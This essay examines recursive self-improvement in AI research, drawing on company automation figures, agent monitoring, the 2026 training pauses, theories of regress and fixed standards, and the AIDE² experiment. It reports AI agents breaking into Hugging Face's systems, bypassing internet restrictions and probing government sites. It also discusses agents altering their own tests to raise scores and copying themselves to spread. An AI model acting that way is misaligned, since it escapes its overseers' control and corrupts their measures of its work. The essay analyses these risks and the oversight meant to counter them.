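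Models have begun to take over parts of this work. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the changes can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that reviewing every change this way would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The analysis covers only bugs that the company already knew about, and it doesn't show how many harmless changes the reviewer would have held up.

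People review very little of what Anthropic's AI agents do. In August 2026, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. Raj reports that an online monitor checks every action before it runs. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. This low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmful actions the monitor let through. The system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and escalates about 50 of the highest-priority cases to people. People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and their ability to catch problems depends on the software that ranks the cases.

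Rollback works less well at the process level than at the object level. Suppose engineers install a new test suite on day 10 and discover on day 30 that it rewards a bad habit. They can restore the old suite in a minute, but for 20 days the selection rule has kept variants that scored well on the faulty suite, and each later variant descends from them. The engineers have to either return to the agent of day 10 and lose 20 days of work, or rescore every variant since then on the restored suite. Even when a new suite is better than the old one, 120 passes on each don't measure the same ability, so someone has to run the older agents on the new tests before comparing them with newer ones.

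### Fixed loops and the case for handing them over

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents need to take over part of engineers' work of designing these loops and updating them when they stop working. They borrow the term "metacognition" from psychology, where it means thinking about one's own thinking. In their framework, it covers knowing what one can do and which learning strategies exist, planning what to learn and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. Metacognition is extrinsic when people or a mechanism they programmed controls these functions, and intrinsic when the agent does. People build and instruct every agent at the start, so the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

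Their three case studies illustrate the distinction. STaR, a 2022 method for training a model to reason, starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems with answers only. The model attempts the problems, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. For problems it gets wrong, the model receives the answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The model does not control any part of how it is trained. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, keeps a library of skills as small programs and chooses its next task based on what it can already do. It outperformed a version that followed an expert's curriculum, but it acquired every new skill through the same procedure. In Generative Agents, simulated characters reflect on their experiences and change their plans. The system aims to imitate human behaviour rather than solve problems, so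 it adds little evidence about self-improvement.

Liu and van der Schaar argue that a fixed loop should eventually fail because both the tasks and the agent change. STaR's loop needs problems with known answers, so it can't move unchanged to a domain without an answer key. As the agent improves, simple corrections that once helped it a great deal may hardly help at all, and its ability to produce solutions can outgrow its ability to check them. The coding agent's test suite has a similar weakness. It may be useful when the agent passes 120 of 200 tests, but at 195 it can no longer distinguish a good change from a very good one.

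These are good reasons to expect the loop to need changing, but they don't show that the agent should change it. Engineers can write harder tests too. The argument for intrinsic metacognition is therefore that it would save people from having to step in again with every new domain and every jump in ability. There is little evidence that agents do it better. STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents differ in almost everything, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of metacognition, and Liu and van der Schaar say that their hypothesis still needs systematic study. Voyager's win over the expert curriculum is the most direct support, but it concerns only the choice of what to learn, and few if any systems in 2025 revised how they learned.

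They also want people to stay involved. An agent with complete control could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from what people value. They suggest three ways to share the work. People and agents can split the functions according to their strengths. People can set the objectives and constraints while the agent manages its own learning within them, which is close to how AI companies now describe their research. Or people can hand over control gradually as the agent becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent, though it would be difficult to judge when the agent is ready for more control.

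### How much of the process AI now carries

Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The most quoted figure is Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of production code that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures who decided what to build. Claude could write all of the merged code whether an engineer specified a feature in detail or asked it to find something worth fixing.

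Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research and development tasks on a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person in the loop). At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, as Raj reports. No measured area had reached AL5.

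Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a lenient rater could count much collaboration as leadership. A constant bias would distort the measured share more than its trend, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too steep for modest leniency to explain. Having people rate a sample of the same tasks would still help. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees.

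OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents were still contributing less effort than people. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth a day at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

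Agent-workdays measure effort, including effort spent on bad ideas. Over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings, and found that use had grown across the phases since January but high-level planning remained rare. This agrees with Anthropic's account, and agents at both companies do most of their work on questions that people have already chosen.

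An outside review, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* from the research organisation RAND, came to much the same conclusion. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The finding covers only disclosed systems, and Sarma and colleagues also point out that no systematic reporting exists on how much research the laboratories have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many model improvements trace back to ideas from AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in November that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to Anthropic's model training, according to a post by McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced.

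They also regard the agents as a security problem because the agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence the models it helps to build.

Staff surveys can't fill the gap in reporting. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. The absence of AL5 work is therefore weak reassurance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and several that track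 whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with it.

### The part that people do sets the pace

Suppose a research cycle takes ten working days, and AI speeds up eight of them tenfold while people do the other two at the old speed. The eight days shrink to 0.8, so the cycle takes 2.8 days and the whole runs about 3.6 times faster. Making the AI faster still hardly helps. Even if its part took no time at all, the people's two days would remain, and the cycle could never run more than 5 times faster. For a share p of the original time and a speed-up s of that share,

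overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

and the ceiling is 1/(1 − p). In computing this is Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up tenfold | Overall speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

In this formula, p is a share of time, so Anthropic's 80% of merged code can't be used as its value. If writing code used to take 30% of a research cycle, and AI now writes 80% of the code ten times faster, then p is 0.24 and the cycle runs only about 1.3 times faster. AI also speeds up other parts of the work, so the real speedup may be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the share of code.

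People's share of the cycle time may also grow. If agents produce so much code that checking it takes three days instead of two, the cycle that originally took ten days takes 3.8, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.6. Anthropic has already found that human review became a new bottleneck as more code moved through the company, and its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Experiments can also hold up the work, because hardware limits how quickly a training run finishes, whoever wrote the code. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks and computing power to become tighter constraints as others ease.

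Running several projects at once can raise a researcher's output to the ceiling of 5, but not above it. A researcher who spends two days on each project while agents work on the others can finish five projects in the ten days that one used to take. Those five projects take up all ten of the researcher's days.

A C activity would help more by reducing the people's two days than by making the AI faster still. Doubling the AI's speed again, from 10 to 20 times, raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to about 4.2. Halving the people's two days instead raises it to about 5.6. Better code-review tools or less review could achieve that. A company under competitive pressure therefore has a strong reason to give up some human checks, and that reason becomes stronger as the company automates more of the other work.

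### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, people at two leading companies used their control of the improvement process to slow it down. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts and adjusts its weights. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI strengthened its security, testing and monitoring during the pause. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), training aimed at models for deployment stopped for two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier of its reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

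A pause stops the outer loop so that people can repair it before it produces another version. The pause by itself changes neither the agent nor the procedure that improves it. OpenAI's new monitoring did change the process level, but whether it was a meta-improvement depends on what "better" means. If later models are safer but take longer to train, the change was an improvement only if safety counts toward the score.

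The August repairs were not enough. In late September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

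Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. OpenAI's September pause had a clear trigger, but the condition for lifting it was the company's own confidence, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI was also its own judge and had a commercial interest in the decision. It still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it admits, as quoted in Fortune (2026), that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, and Anthropic accepts that such a pause achieves much less than a coordinated one.

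In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies must deliberately slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sets out the five principles for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay. They include evaluators inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under a legal speed limit, a company could not resume that work simply because its own staff had become confident again. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports binding rules but thinks that even Anthropic's practices, which the company offers as an example to the industry, are far from adequate.

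## The regress of improvers and the three meanings of a fixed level

Engineers who hand the process level over to a program have a new program to look after. Suppose the coding agent's engineers write an improver that reads failure logs and proposes edits, and after a month they notice that it only ever edits prompts. They can repair it themselves, or they can write a second program that improves the improver. The second program will have blind spots too, and something has to find those. This regress led Zhang and colleagues to build an agent that edits its own improver. Written out as premises, it runs:

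1. Every improver has limits, because its design determines which changes it proposes.
2. To remove a limit, something has to improve the improver.
3. Whatever does that is an improver too, so it also has limits.

If each improver can change only the one below it, any finite stack has a top improver that nothing in the system can change. Adding an eleventh improver to a stack of ten makes the tenth editable and leaves the eleventh fixed.

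The top improver doesn't necessarily put a ceiling on the agent. A very simple fixed program could write out every possible program in order of length, and it would eventually produce the code of any agent that a computer can run. But with 100 different characters there are 10²⁰⁰ possible programs of 100 characters, so in practice it would never reach anything useful. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about what an improver finds with the time and money available.

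It also doesn't follow that another level is worth building. Suppose the improver helps the agent pass 10 more tests each month. A second program that makes the improver 10% more effective adds 1 test a month, and a third that makes the second 10% more effective adds a tenth of a test. These figures assume that each program improves the one below it only once. If the programs keep making improvements every month, the gains compound and the higher levels matter far more.

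### Three ways out

The simplest response to the regress is to stop adding levels, build the top one as well as possible, and leave it unchanged during the run. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with the prompt used to tell each agent what to improve. Any blind spots in the top level then remain until someone fixes them between runs.

Another response is to let a level improve itself, so premise 2 no longer requires a further improver. If the prompts-only improver can edit its own instructions, it can delete the line that restricts it to prompts. But it has to notice that line first, and its current design determines whether it does. An improver that never examines its own instructions may keep the restriction forever, even though it is allowed to remove it. Self-editing therefore removes the guaranteed limit, but the improver's progress still depends on its starting design.

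The remaining response is to let the hierarchy go on without end and show that it converges, so that beyond some point another level changes nothing. The hierarchy has then reached a mathematical fixed point, an input that a function returns unchanged. This is easy to confuse with a fixed level, but a small example separates them. Suppose an agent deletes half of its notes every month and then writes 60 new ones. If it starts the month with x notes, it ends with

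F(x) = 60 + x/2.

Suppose an agent starts with no notes, and each month it deletes half of its notes and then writes 60. It has 60 notes after one month, then 90, then 105, and the number approaches 120. If F(n) = n/2 + 60 is the number of notes a month after it has n, then F(120) = 120, so the mathematical fixed point is 120 notes. The fixed level is the rule "delete half, then write 60", which stays the same from the first month, even while the number of notes is changing quickly. If the agent wrote 60 notes a month and deleted none, its rule would be just as fixed, but there would be no mathematical fixed point because the number of notes would keep growing.

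Convergence is also no evidence of quality. The agent might do its best work with 40 notes and still end up with about 120.

### Deciding how to decide

The same regress arose in theories of rational choice decades before anyone built a coding agent. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The person's knowledge of mathematics implies the digit, so the standard theory requires the person to work it out, even if the computing costs more than the prize. One repair is to count the effort of thinking and choose the decision procedure that best balances effort and benefit, but someone who lacks the resources to find the best action may also lack the resources to find the best procedure.

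Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, tried to solve this by convergence. In his example, a person can take $100 or a payment that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The person can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman treats this ignorance as uncertainty about which of two worlds is real, even though one of them is logically impossible, and he treats computation as a way of ruling out worlds.

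The person's options are therefore wider than they first appear. Call the two original actions D₀. The larger set D₁ adds procedures for choosing between them, such as testing the number on a calculator and taking the $100 if it turns out to be prime. But the person may not know whether the calculator can handle 500 digits, so D₂ adds ways of choosing among procedures, such as buying a book of algorithms first. New uncertainty comes with each new set of options, and new options come with each new uncertainty. Let U(O) be the person's uncertainty about a set of options O, and let D(U(O)) be the options available when that uncertainty can be investigated. Lipman looks for a set where the expansion stops:

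O = D(U(O)).

This is a mathematical fixed point, but the unknown is a whole set of options instead of a number.

Going through all the finite levels D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on usually isn't enough to reach the fixed level. A procedure could run a computation from the first level, then one that first becomes available at the second, then one that first becomes available at the third, and so on without end. Every finite level lacks the later computations, so the procedure belongs to none of them, and combining all the finite levels still leaves it out. If Lipman adds it, the person may be uncertain about that procedure too, and the expansion starts again.

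So he continues past the finite levels with the transfinite numbers of set theory. The level after all the finite ones is called ω, followed by ω + 1, and so on. This works because there is an upper bound on how many different histories of computation one procedure can produce. If the hierarchy is long enough, no procedure can use levels all the way up to the end, so every procedure already belongs to some earlier level and the next expansion adds nothing. The proof also needs a bound on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can use. If one computation could use any information, the set of options would always outgrow the uncertainty meant to describe it, and no fixed point would exist.

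A person with a deadline and an ordinary computer may not need the transfinite levels. Lipman shows that the ordinary infinite sequence converges if each computation has finitely many possible results and uses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and the number of steps is limited.

Only Lipman, as the modeller, climbs this hierarchy, to find a complete description of the options open to the person in the example. Lipman then assumes that the person picks whichever option seems best, which may be to glance at the number and take the $100. That choice can be badly mistaken. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point for any actual person.

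A theory of stacked improvers can therefore be coherent even if the regress never ends, but this doesn't show how to build an improver without limits. Even in Lipman's model, some things stay the same at every level, including the language in which the person computes. No procedure in the model can resolve all the uncertainty about itself, so a self-improving agent that fit the model could not use a procedure to fully determine whether that same procedure was worth running.

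Lin (2014) points out that people in daily life do stop the regress at some finite point, and that the difficulty is to explain why stopping there is rational. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, still treats the regress as an open problem for any model that includes the limits of human thinking.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian stopped the regress differently in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They do not require an agent to choose its actions or its procedures perfectly. They look for the best program that a particular machine can run. If L is the set of such programs and V(l) is the expected utility of running program l in a given class of environments, a bounded-optimal program is

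l* = argmax V(l), over all l in L.

A simplified version of their automated mail-sorting example shows what happens to the regress. Suppose one program reads every address in 1 second and gets 90% right. Another takes half a second to decide whether the address is typed or handwritten, then uses a specialised reader for 1.2 seconds and gets 97% right. If the machine has 2 seconds per letter, the second program is better. If it has 1.5 seconds, the first is better, because the second takes 1.7 seconds and misses every deadline. The half-second spent deciding how to read the address counts like any other running time, so nobody needs a separate theory of how long that decision should take.

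The designer now does the optimising instead of the agent, but the designer has limits too, and finding l* can be much harder than sorting mail. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker target, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on all sufficiently hard problems, speeding up its machine by some constant factor would make it at least as good as any rival on the original machine. This target is easier to reach, but it doesn't settle how close a particular designer will get. Bounded optimality ends the regress by definition, because the best program exists whether or not anyone can find it.

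It also holds the machine, the environments and the utility constant. If an agent acquires a faster computer, the best program may change. But self-modification causes no special difficulty. A program that spends its first hour rewriting itself is still one program in L, and V reflects both the hour spent and whatever the rewriting achieves.

### Why no machine changes its own rule

The British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby had applied similar reasoning to machines in general. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he claimed that, strictly speaking, no machine reorganises itself. He used "organisation" to mean the rule that determines a machine's next state from its present one, as *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* explains.

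To see why he thought this, let s be the contents of the coding agent's files and memory, apart from its improver, and let a be the improver's code. (These small letters are separate from the A and S in the formula for one step of improvement.) The next state depends on both:

s′ = f(s, a).

As long as a is constant, s follows one rule. Now let the agent rewrite its improver, so that a changes too:

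a′ = g(s, a).

The rule for s now seems to change from one step to the next. But the pair (s, a) follows

(s′, a′) = F(s, a) = (f(s, a), g(s, a)),

and F is the same function at every step. For example, let s′ = s + a and a′ = a + 1, starting from s = 0 and a = 1. Then s goes 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. Someone who watches only s will think that the rule keeps changing, from "add 1" to "add 2" to "add 3". Someone who watches both numbers needs only one rule to predict everything.

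Letting the agent rewrite g as well doesn't help. Whatever determines how g changes becomes a third variable, and the three variables together again follow one rule. An outside influence doesn't help either. If engineers change the agent, then the agent's rule does change, but the agent hasn't changed it by itself. If the engineers count as part of the system, the larger system has a single rule. Ashby's conclusion, as *More on self-organisation varieties* quotes it, was that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A part can appear to organise itself only because another part is acting on it. (A language model that picks words at random fits the same argument, with F giving the probabilities of the next states instead of a single next state.)

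Ashby's own machine, the homeostat, had two such parts. Its lower level kept a few essential variables within safe limits, and when it failed, an upper level reset its connections at random. Someone who saw only the lower level would have thought the machine rewired itself.

*Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* (Ashby, 1947) helps explain why people talk about self-modifying agents as though their rules really changed. Ashby observed that a machine's organisation will appear to change if one of its variables is a step function, which stays constant for a while and then jumps. A scaffold behaves like this, since the agent may run for thousands of steps on the same code before an edit changes it all at once. Engineers naturally treat the code between two edits as the rule.

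The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the same observation about programs and minds in passages collected in *Lecture 6 Quotes*, a set of course notes. A program in the language Lisp can rewrite its own structure, so to the programmer it changes itself. But Lisp programs run on an interpreter, a second program that reads Lisp code and carries it out. At the interpreter's level, the interpreter is the only program running, and the self-modifying program is data that changes. Hofstadter compared this to M. C. Escher's picture of two hands that draw each other. Escher, who drew both hands, is outside the picture. Hofstadter called this outside level inviolate. People can change their mental habits, and even the habits by which they change habits, but they can't change how their neurons work just by thinking.

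An agent written in Python has the Python interpreter below it. If the agent edits the interpreter too, there is still the processor, and if it designs a new processor, there are still the laws of physics. Each time the agent becomes able to change another level, the inviolate level moves down but does not disappear.

Hofstadter used this to answer a related regress. If a machine needs a rule for everything it does, it seems to need a second rule to apply the first, a third to apply the second, and so on. The regress stops at the lowest-level rules, which are built into the hardware and run without any further rule. This explains how a machine can get started, but it doesn't solve the regress of improvers, because a processor can execute a bad edit as reliably as a good one.

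### What "fixed" can mean

The claim that some level of a self-improving system must stay fixed can mean at least three things. The fixed level may be the rule by which the system operates, the standard for comparing its versions, or the parts the system cannot write to.

The claim that something always stays fixed is always true of the rule of operation, but it is almost useless there. Ashby's F exists for any system, including one that deletes its tests and starts mining cryptocurrency. A processor runs helpful and harmful agents with the same instruction set. Hardware limits how fast an agent can work and how much it can store, but it doesn't set the agent's goal. It therefore doesn't follow that people will always keep some control, because what stays fixed needn't be anything they care about.

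The claim that something has to stay fixed is true of the standard of comparison if "better" is to mean the same thing at two different times. Suppose an agent starts with 8 points for speed and 5 for reliability. In the first round, the test measures only speed, and the selection rule accepts a version with 9 and 3. The test then changes to measure only reliability, and the rule accepts a version with 7 and 4. Each new version scored higher than its predecessor on the test in use at the time, but the final version is slower and less reliable than the original.

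| Version | Speed | Reliability | Test that accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 5 | – |
| Second | 9 | 3 | Speed: 9 beats 8 |
| Third | 7 | 4 | Reliability: 4 beats 3 |

Nothing forced the process to stop when the test changed, so a system can keep changing indefinitely without a constant standard. Without one, though, there is no reason to call the changes progress. The constant standard doesn't have to be the one that drives selection. Engineers who kept a copy of the original agent could compare it with the third version on both tests and discover the decline, and they could also use a test they wrote years later. So replacing an evaluator during a run, as some systems do, isn't necessarily a mistake.

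Engineers who change the standard, for example by adopting a new test suite, need some way to tell whether the new one is better. They might check whether it predicts customers' complaints more accurately. Complaints are then the standard for judging test suites, and someone could ask whether complaints are a good guide to what customers need. This is a regress of evaluators, and the same three responses are available. In practice, people nearly always stop at a judgement they are willing to trust for now.

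If "fixed" means protected from being written to, no law of logic or physics requires any particular part of the system to be fixed. Engineers choose what to protect. They may put the test suite on a separate server and give the agent no password, or they may leave it in the agent's own folder. Protection can fail if the agent finds a bug in the server or persuades an employee to change a file. OpenAI's restrictions on internet access were a similar kind of protection, and an agent got around them in September 2026.

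*A Game of Self-Amendment* describes Nomic, a game Suber invented in 1982 in which changing the rules is a move. Most of the initial rules are about how to change rules. One rule sets out how players earn points towards winning, and Suber made it boring so that players would soon replace it. Even the rule that players must obey the rules can be amended. Nomic therefore has no constant standard of success and no protected text, but people can still play it. Only the rule of operation remains fixed, in the players' brains and the physical world around them, and it doesn't determine who wins.

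Protecting a standard is also different from keeping it constant. A test suite on a locked server may require the agent to look up facts on live websites. Nobody edits the suite, but its difficulty changes as the websites do, so a score of 120 in March and a score of 120 in June may measure different abilities. A test file in the agent's own folder is unprotected, but it remains a good standard as long as the agent leaves it alone. Protection matters because an agent under pressure to raise its score may find it easier to change the test than to improve, and scores on the altered test won't show that the agent changed it.

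The claim is therefore useful as a recommendation, since the system will keep running whether or not people follow it. If people want to know whether the system is improving by their standard, they should protect that standard from the system and keep it constant, or at least keep old versions of the system to rescore.

### The objection from evolution

Biological evolution seems to be a counterexample to even a qualified claim that self-improvement needs a fixed standard. It produced eyes, wings and brains without an engineer or a constant test. Climates changed, and predators and prey kept changing the conditions for each other. Evolution even altered its own process level by producing sexual reproduction and DNA-repair enzymes, which affect which variations the next generation contains. If all this happened without a fixed standard, perhaps a self-improving AI doesn't need one either.

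The laws of physics and chemistry never changed, so one could reply that evolution did have a fixed level. But those laws are the rule of operation, and no one doubted that this stays fixed. Ashby's work shows how much can happen under such a rule with no standard at all. In his view, any machine that settles down has selected some states over others: "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted by the Principia Cybernetica Web). A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has, in this sense, selected the bottom. Forms that lead to more copies of themselves last especially well, so they become common. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* points out that Ashby overstated the case, because some chaotic systems never settle, but selection plainly needs no one to hold a standard.

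Another reply is that evolution did have a constant standard, leaving more descendants, but which traits meet it depends on the surroundings. Good eyesight helps a fish in a sunlit river, while some fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes over many generations. The standard is like "score higher than your rivals on whatever test is in use", which an engineer couldn't use to find out whether this year's agent was better than last year's.

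Beating current rivals may not produce any progress. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated males, and yellow-throated males sneak past orange-throated males. Each type can spread when the type it beats is common, so three replacements can return the population to the type that was common at the start.

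A stronger reply is that the word "improved" in the objection already implies a fixed standard. Someone who says that eyes improved is comparing early eyes with later ones by a standard such as sharpness of vision, which stays constant even though evolution never used it. Biologists sometimes set up a fixed standard deliberately. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, populations of *E. coli* bacteria evolve in flasks while researchers regularly freeze samples. The researchers can thaw the ancestors, let them compete with their descendants under the same conditions, and measure how much faster the descendants grow. The frozen ancestors serve the same purpose as the engineers' copy of the original agent.

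This reply successfully defends the claim that judging improvement requires a constant standard, but the objection still succeeds against the claim that the improving system has to contain one. Eyes became sharper long before there was anyone to measure them. A self-improving AI could likewise become much more capable without a constant evaluator, so the lack of one is no reassurance about how far it might go.

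Evolution gives much less reason for optimism about where such a process leads. It produced parasitism as readily as eyesight, because both helped organisms reproduce. (Lipman notes that economic models that borrow from evolution still have to assume some behaviour to start the evolutionary process.) Engineers usually want an agent that does particular things for particular people, but unguided selection favours such an agent only when doing those things helps it spread. If agents could copy themselves to any computer they could reach, the versions that copied themselves best would become the most common, without needing an evaluator's approval.

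## A second agent that improves the first

The simplest way to end the regress of improvers is to have a second agent improve the first and leave the second unchanged. In this two-loop design, the outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system scores each rewrite by running the new inner agent on a set of tasks.

### The two loops as one problem

Suppose one task is to train a model that predicts house prices. The inner agent A writes a script, runs it, sees its score on public data and tries again until it has spent $5. It then submits one script, and the system scores that script on private data. If xᵢ is the agent's i-th attempt, then

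xᵢ = A(earlier attempts, their public scores).

The agent's grade is the average private score of its submissions on T tasks:

g(A) = (private score on task 1 + … + private score on task T) / T.

The outer agent M follows the same procedure one level up. Its attempts are whole agents, and it sees their grades:

Aₖ = M(earlier agents, their grades).

The loops form a nested optimisation. The outer loop searches for the A with the highest g(A), which depends on the solutions A finds in its own search on each task within the budget. M therefore can't get a score for a rewrite until the new agent has completed a search on every task.

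The grade is useful only if M can't raise it without improving A. If M could edit the scripts that A submits, it could solve the tasks itself, and the grade would no longer measure A. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) lists permissions for this kind of outer agent (*harness* is a common name for a scaffold). The outer agent may set the inner agent's next goal or change its tools, notes and instructions, one kind of change at a time. It may not edit candidate solutions, call the evaluation program directly or bypass the gateway in front of it. *HarnessForge* (2026) lets the outer agent revise planning, action and memory code, but not the dataset, the evaluator, the model, the program that runs the benchmark or the task labels. Some of these rules are instructions in a prompt, so they depend on the outer agent following them unless the software also enforces them.

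### Weco's AIDE² experiment

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to an agent that does machine-learning research by improving code against a measurable score. All five authors work at Weco AI, which develops such agents. Their system, AIDE², began with AIDE₀, a pared-down version of an earlier Weco agent. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which the company's staff had developed over two years. It also served as the baseline for judging the results.

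The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and every inner agent on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Grading a rewrite cost far more than proposing one, and at the budgets used, Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well on the tasks as more expensive models. The tasks came from three areas: training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for competition-style optimisation problems, and improving other agents' scaffolds. Each inner agent had the same dollar budget per task for model calls and running code, so a rewrite couldn't gain an advantage by spending more.

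M could change how A chose which attempt to build on, what A remembered and which solution A submitted. M could not change the rule for choosing among agents, which always kept the agent with the highest grade so far. The tasks, budgets and models also stayed fixed.

The main run took 8 days, and the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them, the last at step 85, set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-built agent's 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. In the main run, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best on public scores, so a selection rule that used those scores would have accepted many of them.

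The grade is noisy, though. Several rejected rewrites fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, which is small compared with the variation between repeated runs, so luck probably decided some of the acceptances too. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the best agents after steps 47 and 85, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
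|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases), % | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

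AIDE₈₅ clearly improved on AIDE₀ in the first three rows. The evidence that it improved on the agent Weco built over two years is weaker. The two are about equal on FML-Bench, and the gap of 0.014 on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. AIDE₈₅ scores much higher on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than AIDE₀ there, so it is a weak baseline. The weather result is striking because forecasting was not among the selection tasks. Both discovered agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting model on every attempt, while the other two each found something comparable at most once. However, this result comes from a single task with three attempts per agent.

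Most of the improvement had happened by step 47. AIDE₈₅ did better than AIDE₄₇ on ALE-Bench, but the differences on the other benchmarks were within the noise.

### What the outer agent changed

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring attempt, so nearly all its later attempts could descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite", and divides its effort between strategies that have scored well and those it has tried less. Every five steps, it also develops its best solution so far under a different strategy, so it can abandon an approach that isn't working without giving up a good solution.

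The other large change was to memory. AIDE₀ put the code and output of every earlier attempt into each prompt, so its prompts kept growing. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only when at least 15% of its attempts have bugs. On ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, its prompts ended up about one-fiftieth the size of AIDE₀'s. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

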